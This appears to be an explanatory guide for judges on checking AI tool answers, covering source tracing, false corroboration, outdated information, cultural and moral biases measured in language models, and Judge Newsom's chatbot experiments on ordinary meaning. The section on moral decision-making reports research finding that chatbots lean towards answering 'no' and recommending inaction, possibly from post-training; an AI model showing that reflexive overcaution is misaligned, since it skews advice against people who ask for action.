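Suppose a tribunal is hearing the appeal of a teacher who fears arrest for union activity. A tribunal member asks an approved AI tool, with web search on, whether police still arrest members of the union. The question should be neutral, because a leading one makes the tool more likely to agree. The tool produces this answer: "Arrests ended in 2024, when the government disbanded the special police unit responsible. The union now operates freely."

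These two sentences contain at least five claims:

1. A special police unit was responsible for the arrests.
2. The government disbanded it.
3. This happened in 2024.
4. Arrests of union members have stopped.
5. The union operates freely.

A source for the second claim doesn't prove the fourth, since ordinary police can arrest teachers too. That gap is easy to miss in the original paragraph.

The next step is to open the source cited for each claim and check whether it supports the claim. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR. At that rate, if the failures were independent, an answer with 12 claims would have a 76% chance of including at least one unsupported claim (1 − (8/9)¹²). Unsupported claims aren't always false, but the member would have to find another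 source for them or leave them out.

If the source took the claim from somewhere else, the member should follow it back through footnotes, links and named publications to whoever first saw, measured or decided the thing. Where a page gives no source, searching for an unusual phrase or figure and sorting the results by date will often reveal an earlier version. The Le Point video shows why checking the original source matters. The claim seemed to come from a respected magazine, and only the magazine's archive would have shown that it had published nothing of the kind.

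AI can help trace claims. ChatGPT's answer to a question about an online petition in Taiwan was that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence usually improves the answer. The answer is still generated text, so the member should use it only to find documents to open.

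### Ten pages with one origin

The member searches for the claim that the government disbanded the police unit and finds ten pages that repeat it.

| Pages | Where each got the claim |
|---|---|
| Four local news sites | A state news agency bulletin, copied almost word for word |
| Two foreign news sites | Translations of the same bulletin |
| An online encyclopaedia | One of the local news sites |
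| A charity's report | The encyclopaedia, in a footnote |
| A travel guide | The charity's report |
| A blog post with no sources | Probably one of the translations, since it repeats the same misspelt name |

The bulletin in turn reports a single statement by the country's interior ministry, so the ten pages have one origin. The Home Office calls this "false corroboration" and also tells its researchers to watch for "round-tripping", in which secondary sources cite each other.

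Ten independent reports are much stronger evidence than ten copies of one report. Suppose a report like this is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and ten independent reports multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the member started with even odds, ten independent reports would make the claim more than 99.9% likely, but ten copies of one report would make it only 67% likely. Even 67% is too high here, because a ministry accused of arresting teachers might issue the same statement whether or not it was true.

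The member then reads the statement itself. The ministry announced in 2024 that it *would* merge the unit into the regular police. The word "disbanded" first appears in the news agency's bulletin, and none of the ten pages shows that the merger took place. So the second claim distorts the statement, the third gives the date of an announcement, and the fourth and fifth have no support.

A source can be partly independent of another. If the charity had read the bulletin and then interviewed teachers in the town, its report would be a second origin for whatever the teachers described. A blog post that a model generated from other pages adds no independent evidence, and such pages are becoming more common. In ACCORD's *Up and down (and up?) the AI hype cycle*, country researchers say they have become more cautious about AI over two years of using it, partly because of the growth of AI-written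 web content.

One origin can also be enough if it is the official text of a law or a court's own order. For disputed events, the Home Office tells researchers to ask who the source is, what information it has provided and why, and when and how it gathered that information. The Home Office has no fixed ranking of sources, because a source that is unreliable on one subject may be accurate on another.

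### Checking the date

A claim from an excellent source can still be out of date. Checking the publication date isn't enough, since a report published in 2026 may rely on interviews from 2023. The member should record when the events happened and when the source gathered its information, then search specifically for later changes.

The date for which information must be accurate depends on the decision. A tribunal deciding whether someone would be in danger if returned to a country usually needs to know about conditions now, while a tax tribunal may need the law as it stood six years ago. For legislation, the judge should check the official version for the relevant date and whether any amendment had come into force by then, because a legislature can pass a change long before it takes effect. For a court ruling, the judge should look for later decisions that overturned or limited it.

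In British asylum law, the Upper Tribunal issues "country guidance" rulings on the risks in particular countries. Immigration judges must follow them unless, for example, a later ruling has replaced them or very strong grounds, supported by cogent evidence, justify a departure. A model trained on both a ruling and its replacement may describe the older one as binding. The government's current country note should mention any ruling still in force, but its assessment sometimes differs from the ruling, so the judge has to read both.

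### Medical and technical claims

Medical claims spread and become outdated in much the same way. Suppose a disability tribunal asks an AI tool whether a certain medicine causes drowsiness and gets the answer "rarely". The same statement appears on ten health websites, but all of them took it from an old leaflet written before the manufacturer doubled the usual dose. The tribunal can check the claim against the current product information approved by the medicines regulator and any study it relies on. These sources can't show how the medicine affects this particular applicant, so the tribunal would need evidence from the applicant's doctor and records for that.

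Technical claims often trace back to a manufacturer. If a tool gives a roofing material's lifespan as 30 years, the figure may come from a sales brochure and depend on a mild climate and yearly maintenance. A judge can trace the claim this far, but may not be qualified to decide whether a test was sound or applies to the roof in question. If the case depends on the answer, the court needs expert evidence.

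### Putting disputed facts to the parties

The court still has to show the parties any traced fact that could affect the result. They need the claim, the original document and its date, and enough time to reply. If they receive only the chatbot's paragraph, they have to trace the claim themselves. In many courts, judges may not gather their own evidence. A judge in one of those courts should ask the parties to address the point or leave it out.

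Disclosure matters especially in asylum cases because governments usually have more country information than applicants do. *Towards the Ethical Publication of Country of Origin Information* argues that this imbalance undermines "equality of arms", the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case. EIN reports a similar objection to the Home Office's AI tools in a legal opinion, which is not a court ruling. The opinion concludes that using the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality.

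In the teacher's case, the tribunal sends both sides the ministry's statement and asks for evidence of any arrests since 2024. The teacher's lawyer produces a local court list from the previous month naming three union members. The government's representative replies that the charges were for theft. The tribunal can now decide this dispute about recent events using documents and arguments from both sides, without relying on the tool's answer.

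## Checking cultural assumptions and the meaning of words

A judge can trace a claim to its source only if the answer states the claim, and cultural assumptions often go unstated. For example, a tool's summary of a custody file might include the sentence that a mother "left her son with relatives for two years". This may be accurate, but a judge who assumes that only parents normally raise children is likely to read it as neglect. In many societies, grandparents raise a child while the parents work elsewhere, and people there would not usually describe this as leaving the child.

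Researchers have looked for cultural leanings in models mainly by giving them questions from opinion surveys. They have found that most models lean towards Western values, but how this affects a task such as summarising a custody file is much less certain.

### Comparing a model's answers with people's

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about family, religion, authority and similar subjects. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took 2,556 questions from this survey and from the Pew Research Center. They recorded the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave to each possible answer and compared it with the share of people in each country who had chosen that answer. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European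 and South American countries.

The model's answers sometimes differed widely even from those of the country they were most similar to overall. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians had chosen it.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used ten survey questions to place models on an established map of the world's values. One axis runs from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five OpenAI models tested, up to GPT-4o, were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

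Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern with more exceptions. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey and compared their answers with those from six countries. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, a result that is hard to explain by their training data and may be due more to the survey than to the models. The two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the furthest from China, so a court can't infer a tool's cultural lean from its maker's nationality.

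Because most people ask chatbots for help rather than opinions, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas instead of survey questions. The dilemmas were presented as coming from people in ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would suggest. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and for questions about arranged marriage and a wife's career.

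The size of these gaps is doubtful because the survey had no question that matched each dilemma. For arranged marriage, the comparison used local attitudes to divorce, but a person can disapprove of divorce without wanting their parents to choose their spouse. The two scoring models' results were also only moderately correlated (0.58).

The direction of the bias also varied. Advice to Japanese users was more group-oriented than Japanese survey answers, which suggests that it reflected an outdated stereotype. The models' advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than local opinion.

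*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate images of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale. The models' ratings were closer to those of Chinese raters (1.03 points away on average) than to those of American raters (1.37 points). Much of this difference arose because the models tended to avoid low scores, which happened to match the more generous Chinese ratings on many disputed images. Similarly, a tool that seems to respect a foreign custom may just be avoiding negative judgements.

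### Whether the local language or a named country corrects the lean

Translating a question does little by itself to bring a model's answers closer to local opinion. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers remained closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models. It measured how far each instruction moved a model's answers towards those of local people, using 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the models started at roughly 0.31 to 0.37.

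| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Told to answer as a local | Asked to predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

A negative figure means that the answers moved away from local opinion. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but GPT-5.4 still closed only about a fifth of the gap. It could not have closed the whole gap with a single answer, because people in the same population disagree. If 60% say yes and 40% say no, either answer differs from the views of at least 40%. The improvement was greatest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy.

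Naming a country can also make answers less accurate. Tao and colleagues found that it brought answers closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. It reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's values from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased the distance for Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. When Luther and Brown told their eight models to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to American values than to French ones. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted well to China when prompted in Chinese or told the country, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek's own models did not.

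A more serious problem for courts is that naming a country in a prompt can lead the model to answer with a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues gave a model a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians surveyed had called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" less than 1%, citing Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. A judge who received that explanation would have learned a stereotype about Russians that fewer than a third of those surveyed fit.

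### What survey scores can tell a court

Models' survey answers also depend on how the questions are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the options and changed whether models replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

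Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, calculated how much of a model's apparent position was noise:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation when repeated + variation when reworded) ÷ variation between models

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point question vary by 0.5 when the question is repeated and by 1.5 when it is reworded, while different models' average answers vary by 1.6. The first two variations add up to 2.0, and dividing that by 1.6 gives a ratio of 1.25, so the noise is larger than the difference between models that the question is meant to measure. In a test of 12 models, the ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units on the map that Tao and colleagues used.

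The general lean remained despite this criticism, as all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expressive half. Their ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so a high value makes it hard to rank two tools but doesn't show that either is neutral. Better questions may make the ranking more reliable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of defensible choices in realistic scenarios. The models stayed in roughly the same order across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale.

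A model's survey answers may not predict what it does in a real task. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that the values in models' questionnaire answers often differ from those in open-ended conversation. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. Another study they cite found correlations below 0.3 between questionnaire answers and behaviour in a donation task. A court may therefore learn almost nothing about a tool's summaries from its good cultural score. It would learn more by running paired tests on its own files.

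### Credibility, family life and customary law

The evidence from realistic tasks is thinner than the evidence from surveys, and little of it comes from legal work.

| Legal task | Assumption a tool might add | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a marriage | A parent's involvement is pressure | Individualist lean in advice on marriage; not measured in case summaries |
| Summarising health evidence | Distress is a medical problem | Language changed models' assessments of depression |
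| Assessing a witness | Looking away or forgetting a date suggests lying | Plausible; the survey studies did not test it |
| Applying customary law | An old written account is the current rule | Plausible; likely where little of the law is written |
| Translating testimony | "Yes" means the same in every language | Plausible; a bilingual person can check it |

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models given the same information about a friend rated the friend's depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A disability tribunal that translates a Chinese statement into English before asking for a summary could therefore get one that makes the claimant's health seem worse. The study doesn't show which language gives the more accurate assessment.

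Cultural assumptions could do the most harm when they affect judgments of credibility, because credibility is often all the judge has to go on. If a hearing note records that a witness looked at the floor, a tool may describe the witness as evasive, but in some communities younger people look down to show respect to an official. Most tools read only the transcript, so they also lack the tone and context that might correct that impression.

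Dates raise similar problems. Suppose an Ethiopian asylum seeker says that soldiers arrested him in 2010 and that he left the country a few weeks later, but his passport shows that he left in 2018. A tool might report an eight-year contradiction. But the Ethiopian year 2010 ran from September 2017 to September 2018 in the Western calendar, so the dates may agree. A strong model might notice this if the prompt mentioned Ethiopia, but the judge should still ask the claimant which calendar he used.

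English law distinguishes an arranged marriage, to which both people consent, from a forced one. In family cases, an AI tool can mistake either for the other. A model with an individualist bias might describe a family's introduction of a suitor as pressure, while one given the family's background might describe real threats as tradition. Both mistakes distract the judge from whether each person freely agreed.

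The same applies to controlling behaviour between partners. Mitchell, writing in the barristers' magazine Counsel, argues that judges should closely scrutinise AI summaries and first drafts in such cases. Mitchell gives reasons for this warning but no measurements. The risk is easy to see, though, because coercive control often consists of small acts that look harmless separately. If a wife hands her wages to her husband's mother, that may be a shared household budget or part of a pattern that prevents her from leaving. If she also had to beg for bus fare, a summary that omits this could remove the evidence that distinguishes the two.

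Models are particularly weak on customary and Indigenous law because much of it is oral. The available text may come from colonial officials or outsiders, and may describe rules that the community has since changed. Some communities also restrict who may share certain knowledge. Naming the community in a prompt can't supply the missing text, and the model may substitute the customs of a better-documented neighbour. If a widow's right to land depends on a customary rule, the court needs evidence from people who live under it, including some who don't benefit from the version their leaders describe.

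Translation can change testimony before it is summarized. A Japanese or Korean speaker who is asked "You didn't see him?" may answer "yes" to mean "that's right, I didn't". A literal English translation reverses the meaning. When a short answer matters, the judge should have a qualified interpreter check the recording. If the witness is still available, the judge should also ask the question again in a positive form.

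### Judge Newsom's experiments in Snell and Deleon

Courts also need to know what people commonly mean by particular words. Many American judges begin with a text's "ordinary meaning", or how an ordinary speaker would understand it. To find it, they usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and sometimes on surveys or searchable collections of real writing (corpora).

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. After a child was injured on it, his insurer refused to cover him. The policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co. (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer on a ground that did not depend on the meaning of "landscaping". Snell had stated in his insurance application that he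 did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the meaning of "landscaping". One dictionary limited it to changes in plant cover, which would exclude a path. Another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a garden to keep water out of a basement. A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Its answer covered changes to land for aesthetic or practical purposes, including paths and fences, and matched Newsom's own impression. Newsom next asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, a step he conceded might have been a mistake. ChatGPT answered that it could be, and Google's chatbot gave a less definite answer.

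Newsom argued mainly that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, from novels to online comments. Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes 'Modest Proposal'* counts five benefits and four drawbacks in the opinion. Newsom proposed only that chatbots might provide "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other tools (quoted in AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*).

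In September 2024, the same court decided United States v. Deleon, about a robber who had threatened someone with a gun. Sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a person to facilitate the crime. Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court, held that an earlier ruling controlled the outcome. Newsom again wrote separately. He consulted the chatbots again because dictionaries define single words and this dispute concerned a phrase. He asked them the same question repeatedly to see how the answers changed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), and still regarded the chatbots as a complement to other methods.

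The chatbots' answers did not decide either case, but the idea of consulting them has supporters beyond one judge. LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom’s Arresting Candor in a Momentous Opinion* suggests that a chatbot may represent the person on the street better than any one person could. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarises the broader argument: a model may approximate what most readers would understand, leave judges less room to pick a convenient dictionary, and cost very little. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* calls such models useful but prone to error and bias, and asks whether they have a place in legal analysis.

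### Whose usage, from where and from when

Training data contains a vast amount of ordinary usage, but also dictionaries, encyclopaedias and arguments about words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompting from the bench* that a model asked for a definition probably draws more on what people have written about a word than on how they use it. The Snell opinion contains an example. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, which refers to "the visible features of an area of land", and ChatGPT's definition uses the same eight words. This doesn't prove copying, but ChatGPT may well have given the court a datapoint it already had.

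Even genuine usage in training data comes disproportionately from people who write a lot online, and most speech never becomes text. An insurance customer who rarely writes anything may use "landscaping" differently from gardening bloggers.

American English dominates the training text, so Newsom's argument is strongest when an American court is looking for American usage. In England, the pavement is where people walk, but in American usage it can be the surface of the road. If an English by-law forbids parking "on the pavement", a model that follows American usage could extend the ban to cars parked on the street. A judge can name England in the prompt, but local meanings in smaller places, such as the meaning of a word used only by fishermen in one county, may hardly appear in the data.

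A court may also need to know what a word meant in the past. *Speaking of Language* (2026) notes that judges may look for how the public would understand a text today or would have understood it when the law was enacted. A customs schedule from 1995 that lists "tablets" probably means pills or writing pads, while most recent text about tablets concerns computers. A judge can limit a corpus search to documents from 1995, but a chatbot told to answer as if in 1995 can't exclude what it learned from later text.

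Post-training also changes the answers. Purushothama and colleagues asked language models whether insurance would cover 138 losses, such as damage to a satellite navigation device described as a car "accessory". A small version of Llama answered that 80 were covered before post-training, and that none were after it had been trained to follow instructions. Ordinary usage was the same in both cases, so at least one set of answers reflected it poorly.

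### Comparing chatbots with ordinary readers

Purushothama and colleagues took the 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier study that had asked more than 1,300 American English speakers the same questions. They tested 15 models, worded each question in nine ways, and checked whether the models' answers agreed with each other and with people's.

Each model gave nine answers to each scenario, for a total of 2,070 sets of answers. All but nine of these sets contained both "covered" and "not covered". A party who wanted a particular answer could therefore try different wordings until one produced it.

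That result understates how stable the better models were. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the models as a group were unanimous only 33% of the time.

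GPT-4's agreement with people was moderate at best. Its answers to the simplest wording predicted the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, while always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. The 83% is generous because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no. In one scenario, an artist's cracked bathtub leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the damage was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

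Most of these models were small, and all are now old. The first word of each reply counted as the answer, so the models could not reason before responding. Current models would probably be more consistent, but that would not show that they agree with the public. A court would need new human surveys to find out.

Judges have also asked chatbots about common knowledge. In Ross v. United States (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned a conviction for leaving a dog in a hot car. A dissenting judge cited ChatGPT's answer on whether doing so was harmful. Such questions are factual, so a judge who relies on a chatbot's answer may be adding evidence that neither party has seen.

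A chatbot is more useful for listing the possible meanings of a word than for choosing between them. The judge could ask: "List the senses in which people in Alabama might use 'landscaping', with an example of each and any difference between gardeners and their customers." The judge can then look for those senses in dictionaries and dated local texts, and invite the parties to comment. If the judge instead asks directly whether the trampoline counts as landscaping, the chatbot will answer the case itself, and that answer is difficult to disregard afterwards. If enough money is at stake, a party can pay for a properly designed survey of real people.

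### Checking an answer for cultural assumptions

In the custody case, the judge could begin by asking the tool: "List the assumptions about family life, gender, religion or custom in this summary, and quote the sentence that depends on each." The tool might list the assumption that children normally live with their parents and quote the sentence about the mother who "left" her son. Asking for quotations makes the tool less likely to give only a general remark about cultural sensitivity.

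The list of assumptions is also AI-generated and may omit the most important one. The judge should therefore check every remark that counts against a party and ask what must be normal for it to be a criticism. For example, a parent's two-year absence suggests neglect only if parents in that position usually stay.

The judge can then run the request again in a new conversation and name the culture: "The family comes from northern Ghana. Summarise the same documents." Asking for a prediction also helps, and worked best in the test by Wedgwood and colleagues. For example, the judge could ask, "How might different people in this community describe the arrangement, and where would they disagree?" Asking about disagreement makes a single stereotype less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

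Suppose that in the second summary the mother "placed her son in his grandmother's care". The change shows that the first summary's wording depended on an unstated assumption, but the new wording may also be wrong, because the model may simply have associated Ghana with large families. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the country, or both summaries may contain the same mistake.

The judge should settle the point with material that the tool did not produce. In England and Wales, the Equal Treatment Bench Book is a sensible place to start. A judge can consult it before seeing any AI summary and may find that it describes a common misunderstanding about a religion or ethnic group. But it is general guidance, and can't establish what one community in northern Ghana does or what this mother intended.

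When a custom is disputed, the court needs an expert or witnesses from the community. The judge should ask how an expert knows about the practice, how recent that knowledge is, and whether any of the expert's report came from a chatbot. Community witnesses of different ages, sexes or status may disagree, and a leader may describe how people ought to behave rather than how they do. The parties should be able to question all of this evidence.

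Courts should never accept an AI-generated description of a culture as evidence of its customs. Nobody can cross-examine the model about the source of its description, which may mix the customs of several peoples or repeat a century-old account. If the description mentions a book or study, the judge can read that work and treat it like any other source.

Even reliable evidence about a community shows only what is common there, but the court has to decide what happened in one family. The mother's phone records, the money she sent home and the grandmother's own account would show far more about whether she had abandoned her son.

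## Checking the value judgments in an answer

A court can establish every fact about a family and still have to decide what matters most for the child. Many other legal tests require a similar judgment, such as whether an employer acted reasonably, whether a ban on a protest was proportionate, or what sentence is fair. The law usually lists the relevant considerations without fixing the weight of each, so two careful judges can reach different results without either making a mistake.

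An AI answer can reflect a judgment about which facts matter more without stating it. One summary of a burglar's record might read, "He has three previous convictions but has completed a drug programme." Another might read, "He has completed a drug programme but has three previous convictions." The first emphasises his recovery and the second the risk he poses. A third summary might leave out the programme. A judge who checks each statement against the file will find nothing false in any of the three.

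### Leaning towards "no" and towards doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 285 people in the United States responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing and whether to allow an assisted suicide. The models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

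The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead, so its answers contradict each other.

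Both tendencies persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday problems from Reddit. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that they did not test whether such advice changes people's decisions. If it does, a lean towards "no" in advice to a court would favour whoever opposes an application, because most applications ask the court to do something.

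*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of a dilemma, a friend is waiting to be told whether to put down a badly injured deer. In the other, the friend will do it unless someone objects. If a model answers no to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?", the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, so the model's answers are inconsistent about whether the deer should be put down.

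The models answered no to both versions in between 6% of the dilemmas (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (a small version of Gemma 3). Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes to both versions in 23% of the dilemmas, which is just as contradictory.

These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose dilemmas likely to reveal it. The average was about 30% on their selection and 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas they had prepared. The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", since "no" always meant doing nothing. None of the eight models tested is a leading model today.

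### Moral answers in two languages

A model's moral verdict can also depend on the language it reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) asked 13 models whether the narrators had acted wrongly in 847 stories from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The same model sided against the parents in English and with them in Chinese.

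To find the cause, Li and colleagues gave nine of the models each story in one language and told them to reason in either that language or the other. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the story's language shifted them by 3.5. A court that gives a tool Chinese statements should therefore check which language the tool reasons in as well as the translation.

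Nearly all the models were also more lenient than Reddit's users. On average, the models blamed the narrator in 39.6% of the Reddit stories, compared with 53.6% for the users. Those users don't represent any country's population, so the size of the gap means little. The leniency may partly reflect a bias toward the narrator, who in each story was describing their own conduct. A judge who gives a tool only one party's statement could get an answer biased toward that party.

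Newer models may not be closer to public opinion. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared models' moral priorities with those of a representative sample of people and found that the differences grew as models became more capable. A court that buys a more capable model may therefore get fewer contradictory answers, but with moral priorities further from the public's.

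### GPT-4 on Italian constitutional cases

In an early study, *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, Bignotti and Camassa (2024) tested GPT-4 for such a lean using 17 rulings of Italy's Constitutional Court on assisted reproduction, parenthood and the end of life. Seven of the rulings concerned the best interests of a child. The researchers asked GPT-4 five times for its own position on each case, then used software to measure how far its arguments were from those of the people involved.

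The average distance was roughly 0.2 from the applicants challenging the law, 0.4 from the Court and 0.65 from the State defending it. GPT-4 often ignored competing values. For example, when it argued about embryo research, it did not weigh scientific progress against protecting the embryos.

Bignotti and Camassa conclude that GPT-4 favoured progressive readings of the constitution. It may instead have echoed its prompt, because even the shortened case descriptions included the constitutional question as the applicant's side had put it. The prompt also encouraged a single definite position, which would discourage a balanced answer. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but a judge can still look for the same fault in a newer tool's answer by checking whether it mentions what the losing side would lose.

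### Models and judges on the same cases

Two studies have tested models on cases that real judges had already decided in experiments. The first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had considered. The legal issue was whether someone who helps an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if the help was specifically directed at those crimes. Different versions of the file contained different earlier rulings on this point and portrayed the defendant as either remorseful or defiant.

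When the earlier ruling supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times. About 91% of the students did the same, but only 40% of the judges did. The judges' figure is imprecise because there were only 31 of them, spread over four versions of the case. Overall, GPT-4o and the students followed precedent, while the judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant was, although none of them mentioned this in their written reasons.

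The second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), was closer to routine work. It used a car accident case in which the judge had to choose between the laws of two states. Kansas law, as given in the file, limited the injured woman's compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska law would give her the full $750,000.

In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, which has a strict rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the others, it was in South Dakota, which has an open standard: the court decides which state is most closely connected to the dispute and applies that state's law. Posner and Saran counted the state where both parties lived as the correct choice.

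By that measure, 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also followed it 100% of the time. On average across the versions, judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%. They departed from the standard most often when it pointed to the Kansas limit, which many may have thought unjust.

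Posner and Saran doubt that these departures were all errors. The factors in South Dakota's standard also include where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all took place there. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard therefore shows only that it agreed with the designers' reading. Its perfect score under the rule is better evidence that it was right, because the rule has one answer that anyone can check.

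### Where the lean comes from

The main evidence that post-training creates moral biases comes from Cheung and colleagues' last experiment. Llama 3.1 showed neither the inaction bias nor the "no" bias after pretraining alone, but its chatbot version showed both strongly, possibly because raters preferred cautious replies.

*Value Drifts* (2025) found that models acquire most of their values when they learn to imitate sample answers. Later training on people's preferences with common datasets changed those values very little, but data designed to emphasise a value difference could override them.

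Other research suggests that pretraining shapes a model's cognitive biases more than finetuning does. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, finetuned two models, each on its own set of sample answers and, separately, on the other's. They then measured 32 biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models finetuned on the same answers.

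Post-training still had large effects in that study on T5 and OLMo, which are both small, old models. On one measure of whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, T5's score rose from about zero to 0.50 after its original post-training, while OLMo's fell to −0.32.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. Patterns inside the models already matched human moral categories after pretraining, and post-training changed some of them. But a model that can tell loyalty from fairness may still favour either one, so these findings are weak evidence about where a preference comes from. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 was more likely to choose to break a moral rule when acting than when judging, both before and after post-training.

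These findings can all be true if pretraining supplies the possible responses and post-training makes some of them more likely. How much each stage contributes is unknown for commercial products, so Posner and Saran can only guess why GPT-4o followed precedent so closely. The training text may be full of the "official story" that judges only apply the law, or the developer may have trained the model to respect rules.

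### Whether a stable lean is a defect

A model with a consistent bias could still be fairer than judges who differ from one another. Two families in the same position shouldn't get different orders because they were assigned different judges.

Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will flee. A statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, partly because many judges considered other things.

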